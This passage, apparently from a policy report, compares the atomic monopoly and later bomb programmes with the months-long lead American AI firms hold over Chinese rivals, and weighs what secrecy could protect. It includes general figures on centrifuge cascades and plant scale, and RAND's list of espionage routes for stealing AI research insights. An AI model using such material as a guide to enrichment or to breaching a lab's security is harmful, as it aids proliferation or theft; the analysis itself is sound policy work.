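| North Korea | 1980 | Test, 2009 | 29 |
| Iraq | 1982 | None; stopped in 1991 | 9 |
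| Iran | 1985 | None by June 2025 | 40 |

Scholars disagree about many of these dates. Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, writes that Israel could assemble a weapon by 1967, which would cut its time from 15 years to nine. He also counts North Korea's 2006 test, which Hymans treats as a failure. Hymans leaves out Argentina, which an earlier dataset included, because his own research convinced him that it never had a weapons project. India called its device a "peaceful nuclear explosive".

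The starting dates are the weakest part of the table, because a political decision can come long after the technical work begins. South Africa was already building a pilot enrichment plant at its starting date, and France had had an atomic energy commission since 1945, so their times may be too short. Iran's 40 years may instead be too long. American intelligence agencies concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped designing weapons in 2003, so the 40 years probably include long periods when Iran was more interested in being able to build a bomb than in having one.

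### Britain after the McMahon Act

British scientists helped the American project from early on. Ord reports that they told the Americans a uranium bomb needs fast neutrons, which the American programme had overlooked for two years. About two dozen British scientists later worked at Los Alamos. In August 1946 President Truman signed the McMahon Act, which barred the United States from sharing secret atomic information with any other country, including Britain.

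The British still had the knowledge they had gained before the Act. William Penney, a Los Alamos veteran, led the design of the British bomb. Klaus Fuchs, who had given the Soviets the American design, was by then a senior physicist at Britain's atomic research centre. In October 1952 Britain tested a plutonium implosion bomb much like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

The British knew much less about making plutonium, because Groves had kept them away from the Hanford reactors. Their engineers had to design their own, and the first started up in October 1950. It yielded its first plutonium in early 1952, only months before the test. Wartime compartmentalisation therefore probably delayed Britain more than the McMahon Act did, at least on the design of the weapon. The British might have saved a year or so with drawings of Hanford, but they would still have had to build the plant.

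Britain also took about two years longer than the Soviet Union to build a bomb, although it had people who had worked on the original one and the Soviets had only stolen papers. This was mostly because Britain was short of money and spread its engineers over many projects, while Stalin gave the bomb whatever it needed.

### A bomb designed from open sources

In the spring of 1964, the Livermore weapons laboratory in California began the Nth Country Experiment to test how far a country could get towards a bomb without secret information. The name referred to the unknown next country to get the bomb. The laboratory asked two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country "a significant effect on their foreign relations". They could use only published literature and unclassified help with computing. A committee of weapons experts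 answered their questions only in writing, so that facial expressions couldn't give them hints. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. They could have designed a uranium gun bomb much sooner, but they chose a plutonium implosion bomb because it was more efficient and a more interesting problem. Their supervisor, the weapons designer James Frank, later told them that their bomb would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A State Department notice announced a briefing on how "three young PhD physicists, working part-time" had produced a workable design.

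The experiment was easier than a real project in some ways. The physicists had Livermore's library and computers, and they noted some possible security leaks at the laboratory. They were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs, and Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it. They also knew that a bomb was possible and could read two decades of published work on explosives, shock waves and reactors. So the experiment shows that secrecy about bomb designs gave little protection by the mid-1960s, but it is weaker evidence about 1945.

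The experiment also did not produce a bomb. Wellerstein points out in *Weekly Document 8* (2012) that designing a bomb on paper is trivial compared with making the fissile material, casting the explosives and assembling everything without a fatal accident. The experiment's report estimated that a country would need a 200-megawatt reactor and processing plants, which would cost about $60 million to build and $10 million a year to run, and would need several hundred staff. In the catch-up formula, the design part of K had shrunk to three years' work for one person, while M had hardly changed.

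### What cannot be written down

Turning a design into a bomb depends partly on tacit knowledge, which engineers gain by practice rather than from papers. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, by the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995), argues from the history of nuclear weapons and their designers' recollections that this knowledge is crucial. If this is right, a country that stopped designing nuclear weapons for a generation would lose part of the ability, and later designers would have to reinvent some of the work.

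In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them working on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. Frank made a similar point at Livermore, saying that a stolen set of blueprints might convey some basic facts, but that most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer.

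Tacit knowledge would protect a leader even without classification, since it spreads mainly through people. But a lack of it has rarely delayed a weapon design for long. Britain, France, China and India all produced an explosion on their first attempt, and of the countries in the table, only North Korea is known to have had a first test that largely failed. Lack of experience seems to have slowed countries more when they tried to run reactors and enrichment plants.

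### How the centrifuge spread

The gas centrifuge made enriched uranium much easier to produce. It is a hollow cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed, so the heavier uranium-238 collects near the wall, leaving slightly more uranium-235 in the gas nearer the middle. Each machine enriches the gas only a little, so engineers connect many of them in a cascade, passing the richer gas to the next stage.

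*The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) reports that the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 in the enriched gas leaving a typical centrifuge is 1.2 to 1.5 times the ratio in the waste. Gaseous diffusion, the older method, never achieved more than 1.004 times. A cascade of centrifuges therefore needs only 30 to 40 stages to reach weapons grade. The paper puts its power use at about 160 watts per square metre, roughly as much as a restaurant kitchen, compared with 10,000 for a diffusion plant, and the cascade can be hidden in an ordinary industrial building.

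The Manhattan Project tried centrifuges and dropped them because they kept breaking down. Ord reports that fairly minor changes, using existing engineering, later made them work, but that the wartime teams had committed too early to a basic design. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian prisoner of war, helped solve the problem in the Soviet Union. After his release in 1956, the Americans persuaded him to come to the University of Virginia and rebuild what he had made for the Soviets.

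By 1960 American officials were worried. A study by the contractor Union Carbide, which the National Security Archive's *It would "Not be too Difficult" to Build a Secret Plant* (2012) describes, estimated how long different countries would take to get enough enriched uranium for weapons from centrifuges:

- about 5 years for a highly industrial country such as West Germany or Sweden
- about 6.5 years for an intermediate country such as Israel or Brazil
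- about 8 years for a non-industrial country such as Cuba or Egypt, which would need help from an industrial one

Union Carbide then tried it, and within 15 months a team of no more than 15 people had learned to make every component and was running a small cascade.

West Germany and the Netherlands were developing centrifuges in the open, so American classification alone would have achieved little. One American official thought that 20 to 30 other countries had the skills to develop them too. In 1960 the United States reached an understanding with the British, Germans and Dutch to classify the technology. But Zippe had already described his work in an unclassified report, and copies were circulating. Mahdi Obeidi, who later ran Iraq's centrifuge programme, said he got his copy from an Italian on the original distribution list.

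The understanding also did not stop Burr's best-known example of a leak, Abdul Qadeer Khan's theft of centrifuge blueprints. Khan was a Pakistani metallurgist working for Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment consortium. The Christian Science Monitor's *The spread of nuclear know-how* describes a relaxed atmosphere at Urenco's plant in Almelo, where the centrifuge building had a snack shop and workers without full clearance regularly passed through. After India's nuclear test in 1974, Khan copied the blueprints and took them to Pakistan, along with his knowledge of the European firms that supplied the parts. From 1987 to 2002, he and others in Pakistan passed the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

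The recipients took much longer than Union Carbide had predicted. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 but did not test a complete cascade of 164 machines until April 2006, when it made only minute quantities of low-enriched uranium. Iran took 19 years to reach that test, whereas Union Carbide had predicted that the slowest class of country would need eight years to build a weapon. Iran suspended enrichment from late 2003 to January 2006, which explains only about two years of the delay.

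Iran eventually mastered the technology. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its enrichment plants in June 2025, it had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes. Weapons grade is about 90%, but most of the enrichment work is done by the time uranium reaches 60%. Secrecy and export controls may have slowed Iran's progress, but by then they could no longer keep it from getting the material for a bomb.

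### Can anyone build a centrifuge?

The nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp makes the strongest claim against technology controls in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014). He argues that nearly every state can now build a basic 1960s centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could deny it. According to MIT News' *3 Questions*, he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports his finding that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with "only a minimum of technical and human resources". He thinks technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s, when ordinary manufacturing became advanced enough to produce centrifuges.

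Kemp, quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025), writes that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build such a plant to make enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit into a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps $20 million.

Kemp's history shows that many countries could build centrifuges, but not that they could build bombs quickly. Countries such as Sweden and Italy developed the technology but never made weapons, so nobody knows how well they would have managed the remaining steps. Kemp makes an exception for countries that cannot run a research programme. He names Libya and possibly Iraq, and accepts that technology barriers can make such internal problems worse.

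### Iraq and the slow programmes

In 1981 Israel bombed Osiraq, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. According to Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, the attack set off Iraq's secret bomb project because it angered the country's scientists and made them eager to help. Over the next decade they tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods before settling on electromagnetic separation, which had been the easiest method for the Manhattan Project to get working and the most expensive to run. Iraq spent about a billion dollars by Hymans's account, and many billions by Kroenig's, but produced no highly enriched uranium.

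Hymans blames Saddam Hussein's government for ruining the scientists' morale by distrusting them, setting them against each other and ordering them about. In 1990, after invading Kuwait, Saddam ordered a crash programme to make one bomb from uranium that France and the Soviet Union had supplied for Iraq's reactors. This too got almost nowhere, even though Iraq already had the uranium. When American bombing began in January 1991, the government made its top nuclear workers stay in their buildings as human shields.

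The centrifuge part of the project went better. Iraq began it in the summer of 1987 and that year bought part of a German company, H+H Metalform. According to the case study *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the company made machines for shaping thin, strong tubes and also supplied parts and expertise. With help from several disaffected German engineers, Iraq tested a modified version of an old Urenco centrifuge just before the war. This took about three and a half years, though Iraq still had no plant. The progress fits both explanations of Iraq's failure. Bad management slowed the whole project, but the part with the best foreign help moved fastest, so stricter controls could have slowed the project further.

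Hymans thinks Iraq was typical of later programmes. All seven attempts that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, three had succeeded, in about 17 years on average. Six governments had given up, and Iran's attempt was unfinished. If the starting date made no difference, a split this lopsided among the 16 finished attempts would happen by chance about 1% of the time. The 17-year average is much less reliable, because it comes from three programmes that took 5, 18 and 29 years.

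He considers several explanations for the slowdown and rejects most of them:

- **Money.** The countries that failed were on average richer per person at the start than those that succeeded.
- **Experience.** Most of the later countries already had research reactors when they began, which the first nuclear powers did not.
- **The NPT.** Inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s, but programmes had slowed down well before then. Neither the IAEA nor Western intelligence found Iraq's project until the 1991 war.

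Hymans himself attributes the difference to management. The first nuclear powers mostly let scientists and engineers control their own work, even in Stalin's Soviet Union. Most later attempts took place in countries where a ruler could easily overrule the experts, and the more he wanted a bomb, the more he interfered. China is the main exception. Its programme succeeded in nine years, three ahead of schedule, because General Nie Rongzhen protected his experts from Mao's politics. If the programme had taken a few years longer, many of them would probably have been sent to work on farms during the Cultural Revolution.

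Good management is hard to measure without knowing how a project ended, which weakens this explanation. Historians are more likely to praise Nie's management because the bomb went off. But the explanation does account for why building a bomb seemed to get harder while the knowledge and equipment for it became easier to find, which technology alone cannot explain.

### The case for export controls

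Defenders of controls reply that states seeking nuclear weapons rarely develop their programmes alone, a point made in Carnegie's *Parsing Hype* (2010), an account of a discussion between Kroenig and the nuclear analyst David Albright. France built Israel a reactor and a plant for extracting plutonium, gave it a bomb design and let its scientists watch French tests. The Soviet Union gave China parts for its enrichment and plutonium plants. China in turn gave Pakistan highly enriched uranium and a bomb design, and Chinese technicians stayed in Pakistan until an enrichment plant was fully working. Pakistan already had Khan's stolen blueprints by then, so they were evidently not enough on their own.

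Kroenig tested the effect of such help with data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as assisted if it had ever received help designing a weapon, a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or help building an enrichment or plutonium-extraction plant. Twelve countries met this definition. He then used a hazard model to estimate how much each factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will get it in a given year.

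Across all countries, assistance raised that chance by 711%, to about eight times what it would otherwise have been. Among the 18 countries with weapons programmes, the increase was 338%. When Kroenig compared assisted countries only with similar unassisted ones, it exceeded 1,200%. Dropping China, Israel or Pakistan from the data did not change the result.

These percentages look more precise than they are, because so few countries have ever built a bomb. For countries with programmes, the range implied by Kroenig's standard error runs from an increase of about 12% to one of about 1,600%. Suppliers may also have chosen to help the countries that looked most likely to succeed. Eight of the twelve countries he counts as receiving help never built a bomb, including Japan, which is not on Hymans's list of serious attempts. Kroenig does not estimate how many years foreign help saves or export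 controls add. His results do suggest that a country's own industry matters more than foreign help. Among countries with programmes, having a steel industry and a large electricity supply multiplied the yearly chance of getting a bomb by about 26.

Controls may need to cover more than weapons technology. In *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, Fuhrmann argues that even civilian nuclear aid, which Kroenig's measure excludes, makes a country more willing to start a weapons programme, because it creates nuclear experts and an agency to employ them.

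A control also has to work to delay anyone. Albright, who helped the IAEA investigate Iraq, told a Wilson Center meeting that only the 1991 war, not inspections or export controls, had exposed H+H's role. German courts convicted senior company officials in 1994, three years after Iraq's project ended. Jenkins notes in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that American experts have argued since 1945 about whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for bombs.

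### Secrecy, materials and politics

By the mid-1960s, keeping bomb designs secret probably delayed a competent government very little. The Nth Country physicists designed a bomb in under three years, and every later programme that succeeded took at least five, so a country that started on the design and the production plants together would usually have had a design before it had the fissile material. Secrecy about the plants delayed programmes more, perhaps by a year or two in Britain's case. Classification may also have helped confine industrial centrifuge technology to a few countries until the mid-1970s, but few others were trying to get it.

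Controls on materials and equipment could delay a weak country by years. Iran took at least 11 years longer than Union Carbide's slowest estimate, but bad management, political hesitation and the suspension of enrichment must explain some of that delay. Controls were less effective against a country with strong scientists and a determined government. China tested a bomb four years after the Soviet Union stopped helping it in 1960, although it had already received important parts by then.

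Politics probably made the most difference, mainly by keeping countries from starting. In Kroenig's data, a defence pact with a nuclear power reduced a country's yearly chance of getting the bomb by about 80%, although the estimate is uncertain. He found no clear effect among countries that already had a weapons programme, which suggests that alliances worked by removing the reason to begin. The NPT may have worked the same way. Hymans shows that it did not cause the slowdown among countries that tried, but we can infer little from this about the countries that joined it and never tried. In the catch-up formula, D, the delay before a serious attempt, never ended for those countries.

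This makes the later programmes a poor guide to what secrecy can do against a capable rival. The states that tried to build a bomb after 1970 tended to be isolated, badly governed or both. Two veterans of the American weapons programme, whom Hymans quotes and disagrees with, thought that a well-industrialised country such as Germany or Taiwan could build a bomb in under three years. No such country has tried in recent decades, so the long delays in Libya and North Korea do not disprove their estimate. American advocates of AI secrecy worry about China, which has far more industry and scientists than it had when it built its bomb in nine years.

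## How long have leads in frontier AI lasted without government secrecy?

From 2023 to 2025, the best Chinese AI models were on average about seven months behind the best American ones, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Government secrecy would have had to lengthen this lead, which ranged from four to 14 months.

### Reading a lag off an index

No single test can track AI progress for long, because a test stops being useful once every new model gets nearly full marks. So Epoch combines scores from many benchmark tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). On this scale, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. To find how far a follower lags, we look back to the first day a leader's model had scored at least as high as the follower's.

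The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In the scores Epoch AI used on 1 September, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had reached 156.2 on 5 February, and its GPT-5.4 Pro became the first American model to pass Kimi K3's level on 5 March, with 158.6. That puts Kimi K3 133 days behind, or about 4.4 months. The difference in points also gives a gap of about 4.4 months, since Kimi K3 scored 5.2 points less than Claude Fable 5, the best American model at the time, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year.

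The 133-day figure is imprecise. Epoch's 90% range for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.7 to 159.7, which would put the model 217 days behind at the bottom and 84 days behind at the top. A small change in score can change the lag a lot because the top score rises in steps. An extra 1.3 points would have taken Kimi K3 past GPT-5.4 Pro and cut its lag by 49 days.

Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that American leaders had taken comfort in estimates of a six-to-12-month lead. A lag of about four months was shorter than those estimates, but the headline exaggerated in saying the lead was gone.

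### What different measurements find

Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American developers mostly keep their weights private, so how far open-weight models trail closed ones is a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag using an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, counting from the day each model's weights became public. Two government bodies run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

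| Source | Follower | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese model | 2023–25 average | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight model | January–May 2026 average | 4 or 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | About 6 months |
| AISI | Best open-weight models, hacking only | Mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November 2026 | 64 days |
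| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo | 1 December 2026 | 175 days |

Epoch gives two estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones, using different rules for when an open model has caught up. The lag is four months if an open model counts as caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better, and six months if the open model must score higher. The six-month estimate is probably closer to the truth, because the average gap was eight points, which equals about seven months of progress at 14 points a year.

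Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is the shortest in the table, but it had grown to 93 days by 3 December, because a follower falls further behind every day until it releases something better. Dborin, in *Prediction*, had forecast that a frontier open model would appear on that date. The lag also depends on the choice of index. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reports that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another Artificial Analysis index, but GPT-6 Astra had the top score on Epoch's index, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

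A more useful measure for comparison with the bomb is how long it took for the first Chinese model to beat a given American model. The next table shows these times, based on Epoch's September 2026 scores.

| American model | Released | First Chinese model with a higher score | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | 4.3 |
| o1 | December 2024 | Qwen3 Thinking, July 2025 | 7.2 |
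| o3 | April 2025 | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 9.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | GLM-5.1, April 2026 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Qwen3.7-Max, May 2026 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 7.1 |

The average lead is seven months, and leads have not steadily grown or shrunk. GPT-4's lead over Chinese models was longer, at 14 months by Epoch's count, which treats scores within one point as equal.

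### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, reasoning models that write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI reported that the full version of o1 solved 74% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics exam for school students, compared with 12% for its earlier model GPT-4o.

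OpenAI did not publish its training data, its algorithm or its way of grading the model's answers. It showed users only summaries of the chains of thought, and gave "competitive advantage" as one of its reasons. But its announcement revealed the main idea, which was to improve the chain of thought by large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many problems and the training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Its graphs showed that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more time to think. Rivals now knew that the approach worked, roughly how well, and that spending more on it would bring better results. Hiroshima had likewise shown the Soviet Union that an atomic bomb was possible, but it revealed much less about the method.

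DeepSeek, a Chinese company, previewed its own reasoning model ten weeks later. On 20 January 2025 it published the weights of DeepSeek-R1, along with a report on how it had trained the model. According to the report, DeepSeek started with its ordinary language model, V3, and gave it problems, mainly in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program could check. DeepSeek rewarded the model for correct answers and for laying out its reasoning in the required format, but gave it no worked solutions to imitate. This training alone raised the model's score on the AIME from 15.6% to 71%.

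The resulting model's output was hard to read and mixed languages. For R1 itself, DeepSeek therefore first trained V3 on a few thousand readable examples, applied reinforcement learning, trained V3 again on about 800,000 selected answers, and finished with more reinforcement learning. The report also described failed attempts to grade every step of the reasoning and to search through a tree of possible steps, as chess programs do. OpenAI's announcement had given DeepSeek the right direction but had not specified which of these methods to use.

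DeepSeek was already well prepared, having published its reinforcement-learning algorithm in February 2024, seven months before o1 appeared. Other Chinese companies were close behind it or slightly ahead. Alibaba released a preview of a reasoning model in November 2024, and Moonshot published a similar method in the same week as R1. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distillation, or training on the outputs of OpenAI's models, but o1's chains of thought were hidden, so DeepSeek could not simply have copied them. Other researchers got similar results with small models within weeks of reading DeepSeek's report, so the basic method did not require any undisclosed technique.

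DeepSeek reported that R1 beat the full o1 on the AIME, by 79.8% to 79.2%. On Epoch's broader index, R1 scored 139.7, above o1-mini's 136.6 but below the full o1's 142.7. By that measure, DeepSeek took four months to match OpenAI's first o1 models, but no Chinese model passed the full o1 until July 2025.

The release of o1 showed rivals that such a model could be built, and government secrecy could have hidden this only by keeping o1 off the market. OpenAI and its competitors often announce such advances. Models of this kind set 13 records on Epoch's index between September 2024 and June 2026, and each record showed rivals that a higher level was possible. American classification also could not have stopped DeepSeek from publishing its own method, which made it available to everyone else.

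### What the public scores miss

All these lags are measured between public releases, and developers can have better models in private. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but did not release it until April 2025. Measured from the announcement, the lead over Chinese models is about 13 months instead of nine. But followers also hold models back. Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro 12 days before it released the weights.

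Benchmarks can also make followers look closer to the leader than they are. Once a test is public, developers can tune their models to it, or its answers can end up in their training data. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On an unpublished coding test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%, although the two were almost level on public mathematics problems. *How far behind are open models?*, which compared results on 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. The real gap between the countries may therefore be a few months longer than the headline figures.

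The gap may also be larger in skills that matter to armed forces and intelligence agencies. When CAISI tested how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, GLM-5.2 scored 21% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57%. Kimi K3 did well in general rankings, but the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly weaker at hacking than the newest leading models. However, AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from the six to ten months seen for most of 2025. It warned that the narrowing did not show whether open models would soon repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026.

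American companies were already keeping secrets, so the record also does not show what happens when developers share everything. In March 2023 OpenAI published a long report on GPT-4 that left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Because of similar secrecy, Epoch calls its estimate of GPT-5's training compute speculative, while it is confident in its estimate for DeepSeek-V3, whose developer published the details. The lag of about seven months is therefore the time rivals took to catch up with leaders that hid their methods but sold their models.

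### Did laboratories and countries move apart?

Aschenbrenner predicted in June 2024 that laboratories and countries would diverge sharply over the next couple of years. On Epoch's index, the best American model was then 4.7 points ahead of the best Chinese one. The gap had grown to 8.9 points by the end of June 2026, but Kimi K3 cut it to 5.2 two weeks later. The average lag of open models behind closed ones grew only slightly, from three months in the period before October 2025 to four months in early 2026.

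His forecast was more accurate about the laboratories. In Epoch's scores of September 2026, only OpenAI and Anthropic had models above Kimi K3. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta each scored slightly below it, by less than the margin of error. A few American laboratories were ahead, as he had expected, but by months, and they led other American companies as well as Chinese ones.

The prediction was therefore mostly wrong, unless spying kept the gap small. Spying is hard to credit in the case of o1. Reasoning models were the kind of idea that Aschenbrenner had expected to overcome the shortage of training text, and OpenAI kept its method for building them secret. DeepSeek still found a working method within four months, apparently without stealing OpenAI's.

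### Seven months compared with four years

The American atomic monopoly lasted 49 months, seven times as long as the average lead in AI, and even that was not decisive. But AI now progresses more in a month than it used to. Before reasoning models, the top score on Epoch's index rose by about six points a year, so a seven-month lead amounted to three or four points. The score now rises by 14 points a year, so the same lead amounts to eight points, which Epoch compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The leaders are further ahead in capability than before but no further ahead in time, as Kokotajlo's comparison with two accelerating cars implies.

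AI that automates AI research could make each month of a lead worth much more. For seven months to be worth as much as Kokotajlo's 30-year lead in the industrial era, technology would have to advance about 50 times as fast as it did then. If secrecy doubled the lead to 14 months, technology would have to advance about 26 times as fast. These figures depend on the accuracy of the 30-year estimate, but they show how extra months could matter in a very fast takeoff and make little difference in a slower one. At the tripled pace that Agent-2 produces in *AI 2027*, for example, a seven-month lead would contain 21 months of progress at the earlier rate, a serious advantage but far short of 30 years.

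In such a race, the lead that matters is the gap between the best models each side uses for its own research, which public indexes do not measure. A company that uses a model internally for three months before releasing it is three months further ahead than it appears from public scores, unless its rival does the same.

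## Can research ideas and know-how be kept inside a few companies?

A company can keep a model's weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers carry the methods behind the model in their heads. This is one reason Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find algorithmic insights harder to protect than weights. Many insights are short enough to explain in conversation, and a company has to share them widely to use them, which leaves copies in code, chat messages and slides and on whiteboards. Valuable ideas are not necessarily harder to steal than minor ones. Experts who advised RAND thought even the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, was simple enough to leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

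RAND's framework describes an insight by six properties:

- Size: a short idea is easier to memorise and carry away than a large training system.
- Access: the more employees need the insight for their work, the more people can leak it.
- Medium: a spy needs different methods to get at code, documents and people's memories.
- Observability: outsiders can tell from a product that reasoning models work, but a subtle training trick may leave no visible sign.
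- Transferability: some insights improve almost any model, while others help only with one kind of model or chip.
- Shelf life: a thief gains little from an insight that will soon lose its value.

An insight's transferability and shelf life affect how much a rival would want it, and its other properties affect how hard it is to steal. A training recipe may exist as code, as a document and in several people's memories, so a company that guards only the code has not protected the recipe.

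### How insights escape

The framework lists 44 routes of attack in nine categories. Attackers can run malicious code, steal logins, break or bypass access controls, exploit AI tools, recruit or deceive people, watch and listen, break in, or tamper with suppliers. RAND took 38 routes from its earlier work on model weights and added six for insights. Five of the six involve people: former employees, conversations that draw out secrets, surveillance from inside or outside a building, and reading over someone's shoulder.

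The experts thought several routes were feasible even for an amateur with $1,000, because these routes depend mainly on the defender's carelessness. They worried most about spies who work through people and employees who unknowingly give something away.

These judgments come from 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten contributed remotely. RAND also held eight individual interviews. The experts marked each route as feasible or not for attackers of different strengths, and RAND turned the combined answers into scores from one to five. Most participants worked in security, and RAND listed only one under AI research. Such an exercise can show where experienced defenders expect leaks and which defences they trust, but not how often insights leak or how much a leak helps a rival. RAND did not try to estimate either.

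### Working at ISL4 and ISL5

RAND defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each meant to stop a stronger attacker than the one before. It compares them using an imaginary data specialist, Dr. Chen, who needs to know how another team's secret training recipe depends on the choice of training data.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | How Dr. Chen gets her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
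| ISL1 | Amateurs | Up to $1,000 | She opens the other team's files and reads the whole recipe |
| ISL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | The team's leader sends her a summary |
| ISL3 | Crime syndicates and disloyal employees | Up to $1 million | A cleared colleague writes a summary without the recipe's details, and software logs the transfer |
| ISL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Up to $10 million | Two people approve the summary, and her copy carries a hidden marker that would identify her as the source of a leak |
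| ISL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | She applies through an office, because she does not know who works on the recipe, and the summary arrives on a hand-carried device |

At ISL4, a researcher would leave her phone and watch outside the secure area and work without Wi-Fi. She could discuss the most sensitive ideas only in soundproof rooms, and guards might search her bag when she left. She could work remotely only from an approved office. The company would review her papers and social media posts, approve her foreign travel, and require her to report any relationship that someone could use to pressure her. It would also make her take holidays so that a stand-in might notice anything wrong. It might circulate slightly false versions of a recipe to see which one leaked.

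Under ISL5, a researcher could not work remotely or mention the research outside approved rooms. She would need a government clearance or an equivalent, and might have to live on site. Researchers on the most sensitive work would know only their own part of it. RAND considers this particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas.

The experts mostly agreed about ISL1 and ISL2. Those from intelligence backgrounds generally thought measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms were essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the cost. RAND thinks companies could probably begin on the first three levels now, but might need government help with ISL4 and ISL5. Even a company that reached ISL5 could plausibly claim only to stop most top-priority operations.

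### What secrecy would have been too late to hide

Companies had published many of the main ideas in modern AI before anyone proposed a Manhattan Project for it. Besides the transformer, these include:

- mixture-of-experts, a design in which only a few parts of a large model work on each piece of text, which saves compute
- training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training strengthens the kind they prefer
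- scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve with more compute, data and size

The table shows what secrecy could still have covered from three possible starting dates.

| Secrecy begins | Already public | Published later |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2020 | Transformer, mixture-of-experts and a basic method of training from human feedback (all 2017) | Scaling laws (January 2020); corrected scaling laws and a full recipe for training language models from human feedback (both March 2022) |
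| Early 2023 | All of the above | A simpler way to train on human preferences and a memory-saving way to run models for many users (both 2023) |
| June 2024 | All of the above, and DeepSeek's reinforcement-learning algorithm (February 2024) | DeepSeek's recipe for a reasoning model (January 2025) |

Secrecy would have protected the most if it had begun at the start of 2020, before OpenAI published its scaling laws on 23 January. Those laws gave other developers a reason to spend heavily on larger models. Hiding the transformer would have required a government to act in 2017, when Google's researchers presented it mainly as a better way to translate between languages.

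By June 2024, classification could no longer hide the basic method. Aschenbrenner acknowledged in *Situational Awareness* that the idea of enlarging transformers and training them on internet text was already out, along with many of the details. He thought this was why open models were fairly good. That left the next breakthroughs to protect, along with unpublished know-how such as how a company cleans its data, keeps a huge training run stable and chooses its settings. RAND's experts also valued knowing what does not work, since a rival with that knowledge can skip the failed experiments.

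### Publication

The transformer is the clearest case of an idea that spread through publication. Google's researchers described the design in a paper, and OpenAI built its GPT models on that design. In 2025 a DeepMind researcher said he could not imagine the company releasing such a paper now, according to Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025).

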